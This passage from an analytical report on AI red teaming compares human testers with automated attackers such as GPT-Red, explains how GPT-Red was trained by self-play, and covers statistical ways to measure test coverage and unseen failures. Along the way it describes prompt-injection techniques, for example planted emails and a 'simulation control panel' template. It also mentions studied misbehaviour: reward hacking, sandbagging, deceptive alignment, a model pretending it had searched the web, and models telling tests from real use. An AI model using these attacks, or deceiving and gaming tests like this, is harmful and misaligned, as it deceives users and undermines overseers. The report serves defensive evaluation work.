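Many reports also rested on very small samples. The organisers sent most submissions back at the first review stage, most often because they demonstrated one instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. This requirement frustrated one security engineer, but he went on to demonstrate wider failures and earned $2,350. An automated tool would have helped him, because it can easily repeat a prompt many times, which is tedious to do by hand.

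The evidence on fatigue is less direct. CSET reports that the DEF CON judges worked nonstop through the weekend to evaluate the reports by hand, and OpenAI warns in its paper that exposure to harmful content can reduce red teamers' productivity and cause psychological harm. Neither source measures how many failures tired people overlook. Automation doesn't remove the strain entirely, because somebody still has to read the results. Feffer and colleagues, whose attacks were all automated, read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

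So an expert test doesn't guarantee that a product is safe, and a tool may catch failures that the experts overlooked. But this doesn't show that a tool catches what experts catch. The participant who found the legal-advice failure had a different background from most of the others, which suggests that a red team can reduce its shared habits by recruiting more varied people. Packaged tools have a similar problem. If thousands of developers accept the same default plugins and attack methods, they will all tend to miss the same failures, and running the tool more often won't help.

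## Direct comparisons of people and automated attackers

The most direct way to test whether a tool can replace an expert is to have both attack the same application and compare what they find. Two large studies come close to this, one by Dreadnode in 2025 and one by OpenAI in 2026, and automated attacks did better than people in both. But the people were visitors to a free website and contestants in a public competition, and the automated attacks came from scripts that users had written themselves or from a model that OpenAI does not release. Neither study tested a hired red team or anyone like the travel agency's developer.

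Earlier findings mostly favoured human attackers over automated ones. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that automated attackers often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attackers.

### Dreadnode's comparison on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where Dreadnode posts AI systems for people to attack. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret string that it has instructions to protect. Users can type their attacks into a chat window or send them from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges over 400 days ending in March 2025.

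The researchers counted user-challenge pairs and checked whether each user eventually solved the challenge. They added up the number of users for each challenge to get the total number of pairs, and from that the figure for manual attacks.

| How the user attacked the challenge | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
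| – automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| – automation and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |

Crucible can check mechanically whether a user has found the secret, so its success rates don't depend on the accuracy of a judge model. The gap between automated and manual users doesn't come from people automating the easier challenges. If the manual users had faced the automated group's mix of challenges and kept their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, which is close to their actual rate. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on many of them only a few users had automated anything.

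The difference in effort is a bigger problem. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Across the site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always do so. Real attempts vary far more in their chance of success, and users could return for more sessions, but the number of attempts alone could plausibly explain the whole gap.

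The manual group also includes people who barely tried. Users made a median of 18 attempts and tried a median of two challenges, and 41% solved none. Someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left counts as a manual failure, but few people write a program for a challenge they don't care about.

The labels make this worse, because the researchers had to infer who had used automation. They started with rules that classed sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so the "automated" label partly reflects how persistent an attacker was. A classifier and two language models then helped to sort the less obvious cases.

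The groups also differ in skill. The users who automated had written the automation themselves, perhaps starting from the sample code, so they could program and had an idea worth programming. The study therefore mostly compares determined programmers with everyone else, and provides little evidence about novices who accept a packaged tool's default settings.

The table also doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate of automation, because users may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand. The mixed group would then contain the harder cases.

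Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased, because nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. They suggest that software is better at systematic searching and people at creative leaps. For example, one user's program failed 613 times to get a hidden table out of a database assistant before a small change of wording worked. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a game.

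The examples are plausible, but the data behind the general claim are questionable. The paper gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for the database challenge, although its table records no manual solutions to it. Dreadnode also sells automated red teaming, so it benefits from the finding that automation does better.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than a user's script. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against opponents that are also learning. Wallace and colleagues describe a round of this training roughly as follows:

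1. The training software picks an ordinary task for a defending model, such as summarising email, and a place where an outsider could plant text.
2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to a stranger. It tries attacks on the defender, sees what the defender does, and revises them.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. The software rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
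4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes the task.
5. The software adjusts both models so that the behaviour that earned rewards becomes more likely.

When the defender learns to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, which encouraged it to examine each defender before choosing an attack.

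GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training it took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent commercial models, so no small developer and few large ones could repeat it.

### What 84% and 13% measure

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the contestant writes a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and its reply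 gave the user no sign of it. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

OpenAI built its own replica of this arena, removed the attacks that people had written and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the competition's results. Even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell to at least one attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so 13% is too low to be the share of GPT-5.1's scenarios that contestants collectively broke. It also can't be their success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model.

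In their technical paper, Wallace and colleagues call the measure an "average" attack success rate, which may mean that OpenAI ran a collection of people's attacks against GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. If it used the collection that Gray Swan assembled after the competition, the comparison put the people at a disadvantage. That collection holds 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, but only 109 of them come from successes against GPT-5.1. Contestants wrote the rest for other targets, while GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 itself. Dziemian and colleagues also found that many attacks failed when rerun, even on the model they had originally fooled.

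This explanation is a guess, though it fits the published numbers better than the alternatives. If it is right, the true gap is smaller than 84 to 13, but GPT-Red's 84% on unfamiliar scenarios is still a very strong result.

### Who the people were and what each side had

The contestants had mixed experience of red teaming. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so most of the 464 contributed very little. Contestants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, without knowing which model was which, so nobody had the job of breaking GPT-5.1 in every scenario. GPT-5.1 was also included only in the second of the two main rounds.

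The $40,000 prize pool was modest, at $86 per contestant. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who has entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. Some contestants are clearly very good, but people earning a few dollars per challenge give each one a different kind of attention from people contracted to spend two weeks on one product.

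| | People in the competition | GPT-Red in OpenAI's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Whatever experience each person had | Large-scale training against OpenAI's earlier models |
| Targets | 13 models, chosen freely | GPT-5.1 |
| Practice on the target | Unjudged attempts before asking for a verdict | Repeated trial attacks before submitting one |
| Feedback | The assistant's response, and a verdict on request | The target's full behaviour, with judges' scores and word probabilities available |
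| Goals | Fixed by the organisers | The same goals |

The contestants' budget and GPT-Red's have no common unit. Together, the contestants averaged roughly 600 attempts for each combination of model and scenario, though they made fewer on GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its own models up to GPT-5.5, which may have included GPT-5.1. One could compare the cost of the computing with the cost of the contestants' time, but it is unclear whether to include the training, which OpenAI pays for once and can use many times.

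Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the special training. When it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as the people did on average. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from practice on the target, which packaged tools also offer, rather than from self-play.

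Oddly, one blind attempt by GPT-5.5 matched people who had seen the target respond. Either GPT-5.5 is remarkably good at blind attacks, or the 13% reflects people's average work rather than their best. A company that hires a red team mainly cares about the best attack the team finds, so the average contestant is a poor stand-in for an expert.

### What the GPT-Red result leaves out

The organisers had already decided where the attacker could plant text, what harm to aim for and what counted as success. Attackers could also read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to find much of this out. The comparison therefore covers inventing and running attacks, the tasks at which software is strongest, and leaves out failures that can be found only if someone first identifies a new harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote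 that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

The competition also allowed only one planted message per attack, with no follow-up. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE (2026) goes further, calling it weak at multi-turn attacks and limited on image-based ones, and reports that OpenAI will keep using human testers for both. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier Gray Swan competition, shows a human contestant persuading a medical assistant over several messages to open another patient's records. The agency's most likely attacker is a customer who keeps arguing for a refund, and the 84% figure provides almost no evidence about that kind of attack.

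OpenAI trained the attacker, made the target, built the replica and calculated both scores. That doesn't make the result wrong. OpenAI admitted that its own GPT-5.1 was easy to break, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that about 3.8% of stronger injections still work on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model, partly because the model resists GPT-Red, and that claim is more impressive if GPT-Red is a strong attacker. An independent body with access to GPT-Red could check the comparison fairly easily, because the British and American governments' AI institutes already have the full competition data.

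Another OpenAI result is indirect evidence that GPT-Red covers much of what people find. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition that OpenAI ran against it, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. But those attacks were old, and their writers had no chance to adapt them to the new model. This matters because Nasr and colleagues, using both people and software, broke 12 published defences, most of which had looked almost perfect against weaker or fixed attacks. A better test would be to have people write new attacks against GPT-5.6.

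The agency can't use GPT-Red, so the results for ordinary GPT-5.5 are closer to what it could hope for. But OpenAI got those results with its own set-up, and the version customers get might refuse to write the attacks.

### Why the number of successes can mislead

An attacker can score highly by using the same trick on every task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the same small model. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

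The researchers then used each collection to train the model to resist attacks, and tested both trained versions against methods not used in training. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 against the other version. With only 40 tasks, chosen because the untrained model was weak on them, this single result could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the attackers kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so an attacker could pass them by adding irrelevant text.

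People also reuse attacks with minor changes. In the 2025 competition, the most widely effective template told the model that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks in that group came from one contestant. The competition removed exact duplicates but still counted each reworded version as a success.

For the agency, a hundred versions of one bereavement story are closer to one finding than to a hundred. Counting successes will favour whichever side produces more text, which is nearly always the software, so a comparison should count the different weaknesses each side finds.

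### Newer competitions

Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October the company relaunched the platform with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the launch before there were any results.

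In an interview with Kahn, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described how the skills human attackers need are changing. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an AI agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He also thought an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, the difference between novices and experts is less fixed than these comparisons usually assume, and a tool that taught its users might be more useful than one that only ran attacks for them.

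These competitions may also be making people and software harder to compare. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses the attacks people submit to train Shade, its automated attacker. If Shade beat the contestants, it would be partly because of their own attacks. Gray Swan also draws on both its community, which it puts at more than 23,000 red-teamers, and its automated testing for the public safety benchmarks it launched on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). A company that replaced people entirely would lose this supply of new techniques, unless its software could produce new ones, as GPT-Red did to some extent.

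Ordinary hacking provides a parallel. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams used no AI. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the others overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best team without AI solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team, and three challenges went unsolved by every AI-assisted team.

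The teams chose whether to use AI, so skill and enthusiasm may explain some of the difference. Most of the targets were also conventional computer systems. Still, the results show why averages can mislead, since software can beat the average person by a wide margin and lose to the best people. Somebody thinking of cancelling an expert test needs to know how the software compares with the best.

### How to run a fair trial

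Nasr and colleagues give three reasons why attackers are hard to compare. Researchers test different defences in different ways, so the scores don't share a scale. Studies of whether a defence can be broken at all deliberately give the attacker a very large budget, which makes them poor guides to who does more with a limited one. People also differ greatly in skill. A trial could address all three problems by giving different groups the same application and the same limits.

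The trial needs three groups. The first would be novices with a packaged tool: developers who, like the agency's developer, have built an AI application but never red-teamed one. The second would be professional red teamers without the tool, who could use their normal security software and write short scripts but couldn't have a model write their attacks. The third would be professional red teamers with the same tool as the novices. Comparing the novices with the experts who don't have the tool would test whether it can replace expertise, and comparing the two expert groups would show how much it helps experts.

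Many experts now use attacking models every day, so experts working without them might do worse than they would in a real engagement. For a bank choosing between a licence and a modern consultancy, the experts with the tool are probably the better benchmark. The organisers should assign experts to groups at random. If experts chose their own group, the keenest programmers might all pick the tool, and the trial would repeat Crucible's problem.

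Every participant in the trial gets a fresh, isolated copy of the same complete product, such as a travel assistant with its documents, invented bookings and refund function. They also get the description its owner would give a consultant, but no list of goals. Giving them a list would do part of the experts' job for the novices, and the trial would then measure much the same thing as OpenAI's comparison. The organisers could also plant a few failures to see whether any group misses them. They should repeat the trial with several products, since a result from one travel assistant may not hold for a medical chatbot.

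Each participant gets two working days, including the time to install the tool and sort its findings, with the same limit on messages to the application and the same allowance for renting models. Equal hours show who is more capable, but a buyer may care more about equal spending. If an expert costs four times as much per hour as a novice, the same money would pay for eight days of the novice's time. The organisers should therefore publish the costs and, if they can afford it, run a second version with equal spending.

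Two judges who don't know which group submitted a finding decide whether it is real. Automated reports are easy to recognise, so an assistant first rewrites every finding in the same format, with the steps, the result and the relevant records. The judges repeat each attack ten times on a clean copy and check the payment log. They count two findings as one if the same repair would stop both, so nobody can win by submitting many variations of one attack, such as a bereavement story. The agency's owner then ranks the confirmed failures by how much damage they could do, also without knowing who found them.

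Each participant should submit at most 20 findings. Without a limit, a novice could forward the tool's entire report and leave the judges to find the real failures in it. Choosing the 20 is a fair part of the test, because the agency's developer would have to make the same choice at work.

The organisers of a comparison should report which failures each group found as well as how many. Suppose novices using the tool and experts working without it each find ten failures, but only three are the same. Going by the totals, the tool could replace the experts, yet a company that relied on it would miss seven failures that the experts found. The tool would be a poor substitute for the experts and a valuable addition to them, because the novices would also find seven failures that the experts missed.

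The trial also has to be large enough. To support replacement, it must show that novices with the tool do at most slightly worse than experts, and the organisers should decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. Suppose they would accept two fewer confirmed failures per person, and that people within a group typically differ from its average by about three (a standard deviation of 3). For an 80% chance of showing this when the two groups really are equally good, each group needs about

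2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35 people.

At two days per person, the two expert groups alone would take 140 working days to test a single application. A smaller trial, with five people per group, would probably find no significant difference between novices and experts even if the experts found noticeably more problems, and a vendor could advertise that result as proof that they perform equally well.

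## What coverage means and how to measure it

Suppose a vendor tells the travel agency that its tool gives 90% coverage. The claim means little until the vendor says what the 90% is a fraction of. The tool might test for nine of the ten risks on a public list and never open one of the agency's brochures. Once the developer has chosen a denominator, fairly simple statistics can put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs, or estimate how many kinds of failure the test has missed. But these calculations all assume something about how the tester chose the tests, and attackers have no reason to choose their attacks the same way.

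### Four denominators

The easiest denominator is a list of risks, such as OWASP's Top 10 or Promptfoo's plugin list. The developer can work out her score by counting the entries her tests touched. But a risk missing from the list can't lower the score, so the agency could get 100% on a list that doesn't mention refunds.

A security specialist would probably start with the parts of the system an attacker can reach. At the agency, these are the chat window and the brochures. Less obviously, they include the "special requests" box on the booking form, if the assistant later reads what customers type there. An attacker might want a refund, another customer's details or a false answer that misleads other travellers. Three ways in and three goals make nine combinations, and a tool that only types into the chat window can cover at most three of them.

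*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws a larger grid of this kind, with attackers' targets on one side and their techniques on the other, and places three public benchmarks on it. HarmBench, with 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, falls entirely in the part of the grid about bypassing a model's safety rules, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents. The benchmarks share no cells, so none of them can be used to check another's results. The coverage score also depends on how techniques are weighted. An alternative score that gives more weight to heavily studied techniques is higher, at about 80%, because the benchmarks cluster where researchers have done the most work, which is a poor guide to which attacks are the most dangerous.

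Coverage can also mean the variety of inputs and behaviours in a test. The agency's customers might write in four languages, give ten reasons for cancelling, hold five types of fare, have short, medium or long conversations, and be logged in or not. That makes 1,200 combinations, and 300 tests can cover at most a quarter of them. If the developer also distinguishes trips that start within 30 days, the total doubles and her score halves, although the test is the same. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. The recordings contained 14 activities, but adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement divided them into 78 distinct states, and more of those states had too few examples.

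A low score with this denominator may therefore reflect a detailed description more than a poor test. The agency doesn't need to test all 1,200 combinations. It could cover every pair of values, such as each language with each fare type and each fare type with each reason, in about 50 well-chosen tests. Ignoring variety is worse, because an attack success rate averages over only the techniques in the test. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that the rate can't reveal a weakness to a technique the test omits, so testers should report coverage beside it.

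The owner of the agency cares most about the share of real-world risk, which depends on how often each failure happens and how much harm it does. The invented numbers below are for an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a month.

| Failure | Times per month | Cost each time | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cancellation terms | 100 | €50 | €5,000 |
| Undue refund | 10 | €200 | €2,000 |
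| Leaked passport number | 0.1 | €50,000 | €5,000 |

A tool that tests only for undue refunds covers a third of this list but only 17% of the total expected cost. However, the developer has to guess most of the numbers in that total. Her guess about the passport leak, which might happen once in ten months, affects it as much as the 100 wrong answers she could count.

### Estimating how often failures happen in real use

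A company with an existing product can replace some of the guesses with data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a representative sample of past conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. Because the sample resembles real use, coverage depends on replaying enough conversations and using graders that detect the failures.

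The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. In the one large miss, a newly released model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and it did this 21 times as often as predicted. For that release, the method did no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as before, though it did better on most of the failures whose rates changed substantially.

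The comparison with harder tests is more relevant to red teaming. When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while prompts that had previously caused trouble predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The success rate of difficult attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter a failure.

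The agency has no old chats to replay before its first launch, but it probably has several years of customers' emails. With the personal details removed, these would give the developer a more realistic sample of questions than she could invent. The emails wouldn't contain attacks that only make sense against a machine, so she would still need the red-teaming tool for those.

### A coverage score based on six categories

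A December 2025 study shows what a single coverage score can leave out. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for six categories of failure:

- reward hacking, or satisfying the way a task is scored without really doing the task
- deceptive alignment, or concealing its aims
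- data exfiltration, or disclosing restricted information
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming
- inappropriate tool use
- chain-of-thought manipulation, or giving plausible but misleading reasoning

Their coverage score is the share of these categories in which a method produced at least one finding above a set threshold. They compared their own automated system with four alternatives, including three human experts, and gave every method the same number of queries.

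| Method | Findings | Categories covered | Fewest findings in any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Ready-made templates | 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| The new system | 47 | 6 of 6 | 5 |

Three methods got full marks for coverage, with 18, 23 and 47 findings. The score doesn't distinguish between them because a category counts as covered whether it has one finding or eleven. It does show how many categories the findings cover, which the total number of findings doesn't. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring their system to cover the categories, it still found 44 failures, but in only two categories.

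The bigger problem is that the score counts only failures, not attempts. The experts found no chain-of-thought manipulation, so that category counted as uncovered, whether they had spent a day on it or never tried. This may be acceptable for comparing attack methods on a model with known weaknesses, but it gives perverse results as a measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a product. If the agency's developer fixed every failure and reran the same tests, her coverage would drop to zero. A perfectly safe assistant would always score zero. *AutoPI* measures coverage in a similar way, as the share of attack types with at least one success.

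She can avoid this by reporting both the number of attempts and the number of confirmed failures for each category. Readers could then tell "no failures in 300 attempts" from "not tested".

A red-teaming tool can also cover every category and still miss risks that aren't on the list. Wei and colleagues treat prompt injection as one way of causing the six failures, not as a category, so a tool could cover all six without ever planting an instruction in a document. An undue refund would presumably count as inappropriate tool use, but any other single misuse of a tool would be enough to cover that category. Wrong cancellation terms don't fit any of the six. Wei and colleagues say they kept the list narrow on purpose, which is reasonable for their research, but it means that full category coverage doesn't show whether the risks of a particular product have been tested.

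### What no failures in 300 attempts can show

Suppose the developer makes 300 independent attempts to get an undue refund and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no success at all would be (1 − p)^300. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with her result, she sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

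Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper bound after n clean attempts is about 3/n. The true rate could be zero, but she can't rule out a rate as high as about 1%.

A 1% rate is not very low for an assistant that anyone can try repeatedly. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one undue refund. To be confident that this chance is at most 5%, she would need nearly 6,000 attempts without an undue refund. Software can feasibly run this many attempts, as long as payment records show the result, so that nobody has to read every conversation.

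The 300 also have to be real, separate attempts. If they consist of 30 stories in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a story tend to succeed or fail together, she has closer to 30 attempts, and the bound rises to about 10%. The bound also rises if the judge misses failures. With 300 separate attempts, it is 1.1% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 5% if the judge catches a fifth.

Reusing tests after a repair causes a less obvious error. Suppose the first run finds four stories that win undue refunds. The developer changes the instructions until none of the four works, then runs the same 300 tests again and finds no undue refunds. The rule of three no longer applies, because she has tuned the assistant to pass these tests. She needs 300 new attempts from the same source.

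### Why the bound fails against a deliberate attacker

The 1% bound applies to attempts that resemble the test, and a fraudster doesn't choose his attempts the way the tool does. Suppose the tool picks its stories at random from a stock of 1,000, exactly one of which always gets a refund. The average success rate is 0.1%. A run of 300 attempts has a 74% chance of never using that story, and the developer would then correctly conclude that the average rate is below 1%. But a fraudster who knows the story succeeds every time, and if he posts it on a forum, everyone who reads it can use it too.

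He can find it without luck, by learning from each refusal, trying what worked on another company's assistant, or asking a former employee which excuses the staff accept. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial prompts can turn unlikely failures into probable ones. If he gets in by a route the tool never tried, such as a brochure, the developer has no attempts to put into the formula, so the upper bound is 100%.

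The assistant may also respond differently to tests than to customers' messages. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each set of traditional tests and mistook about 5% of the real ones for tests. This doesn't prove that models behave better when they recognise a test, but it is another reason for the developer to make her test conversations resemble her customers' messages.

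The 3/n figure can also overstate the risk, if the tool is better at finding weaknesses than any fraudster likely to bother with a 200-euro refund. There is no formula for how much it overstates the risk, but the developer can still report exactly what happened, for example that an attacker with the tool's methods and access failed in all 300 tries.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

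A test with 300 refusals and no failures can contain more information than that count, because the assistant came closer to complying with some requests than with others. A request it refused once might get through one time in 50 if the customer repeated it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden probabilities to predict failures across far more requests than they test.

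Their method works in four steps:

1. Collect several hundred requests from the same source as the ones expected after launch.
2. Estimate the probability p that each request gets the bad behaviour, either by repeating it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Plotted against the logarithm of how rare such requests are, the highest scores tend to lie close to a straight line.
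4. Extend the line to rarer requests, to predict how well the best one in 10,000 or 100,000 would work.

Suppose that one in ten of the agency's test stories succeeds at least 0.1% of the time, and one in a hundred succeeds at least 1% of the time. As the stories become ten times rarer, −ln p drops by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it drops by another third with every further factor of ten. The best story in 1,000 would therefore work about 5% of the time, the best in 10,000 about 13%, and the best in 100,000 about 26%. Even though the developer's test might have contained no successes, she could expect somebody to find a story that works one time in four if customers tried enough of them.

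Jones and colleagues mostly tested whether Claude models from 2024 would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but the range is wide for making decisions, since a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. Across all their forecasts of the most effective request, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

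The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, so it helps with the large number of customers but not with the clever fraudster. It can also be expensive, because if the agency's provider doesn't reveal the model's word probabilities, measuring a 0.1% chance for each of 1,000 stories takes around a million conversations. The developer could apply the idea more cheaply by repeating the ten stories that came closest to working, perhaps a hundred times each, before she pays for a thousand new ones.

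### Estimating the kinds of failure that nobody has found

An owner may care more about what else could go wrong than about how often a known failure occurs. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to see. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the best-known solution at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). Good published it in 1953.

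Suppose the agency has 60 confirmed failures of 20 kinds. Nine kinds occurred once, four occurred twice, and the rest more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures:

9 / 60 = 15%

The reason is that nine of the 60 failures are the only ones of their kind. If each of the 60 were removed in turn and compared with the other 59, the removed failure would be a new kind in nine cases, or 15%.

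The 15% is a share of failures, not of conversations. If the 60 failures came from 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals something new is 9 in 1,000.

A related formula, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of kinds from the ones seen once and twice:

20 + 9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 30

Seeing many kinds of failure only once and few twice suggests that many more have not been seen yet. If the numbers were reversed, with four kinds seen once and nine seen twice, the estimate would be only 21. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, uses a closely related formula and describes the result as a lower bound. The agency should therefore read the estimate as meaning that at least ten kinds of failure remain undiscovered, each probably rare.

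#### What counts as a kind

Biologists mostly agree on what a species is, but nobody has classified the ways a travel assistant can fail, so a count of them depends on the rule used to group them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how much the rule matters by grouping the same items according to how many words they share. With a strict rule, nearly every item is its own kind, and the next one is almost certain to be new. With a looser rule, the Chao1 estimate for one benchmark is about 191 kinds in total.

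The same thing could happen at the agency. Suppose six of the nine kinds that occurred once are different sad stories that each led to an undue refund. If the developer treats them as one kind, she has 15 kinds instead of 20, and only three that occurred once. Without any new tests, the estimated chance of finding a new kind drops from 15% to 5%, and the estimated total number of kinds drops from 30 to 16.

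She needs a rule that suits her purpose. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers one option, which is to call a failure new if the existing repairs wouldn't stop it. If the payment system checks every refund against the booking, all six sad stories count as one kind of failure because the same check stops them all. If the only repair is an instruction about bereavements, the story about a hospital is new because the instruction doesn't cover it.

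Repetition can also distort the estimate. If an automated attacker adds 100 rewordings of a bereavement story that has already worked a few times, the agency has 160 failures but still only nine kinds seen once, so Good–Turing gives 5.6% instead of 15%. The formula assumes that the failures are a random sample, so the developer should apply it to tests drawn from something like customers' emails, not to the output of a tool that generates variations on attacks that have already worked.

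#### When to stop testing

Calculating the estimate after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks good tends to end the test at a lucky moment, because the estimate goes up and down by chance. Li and colleagues designed a method that allows continual checking without this problem. It works like a gambler betting on each test that the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below some threshold. He loses money when a new kind turns up and gains a little when none does, so he can only become rich if the chance really is low. The tester can stop once the gambler's winnings are large enough.

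One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds. With correct labels for every session, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a model did most of the labelling and people checked a sample, they had to check only 896 labels, but the method needed 8,943 sessions. An assistant that does fewer things than a coding agent may need fewer sessions. Even so, a small business could more easily decide the number of tests in advance and calculate the Good–Turing estimate once, at the end.

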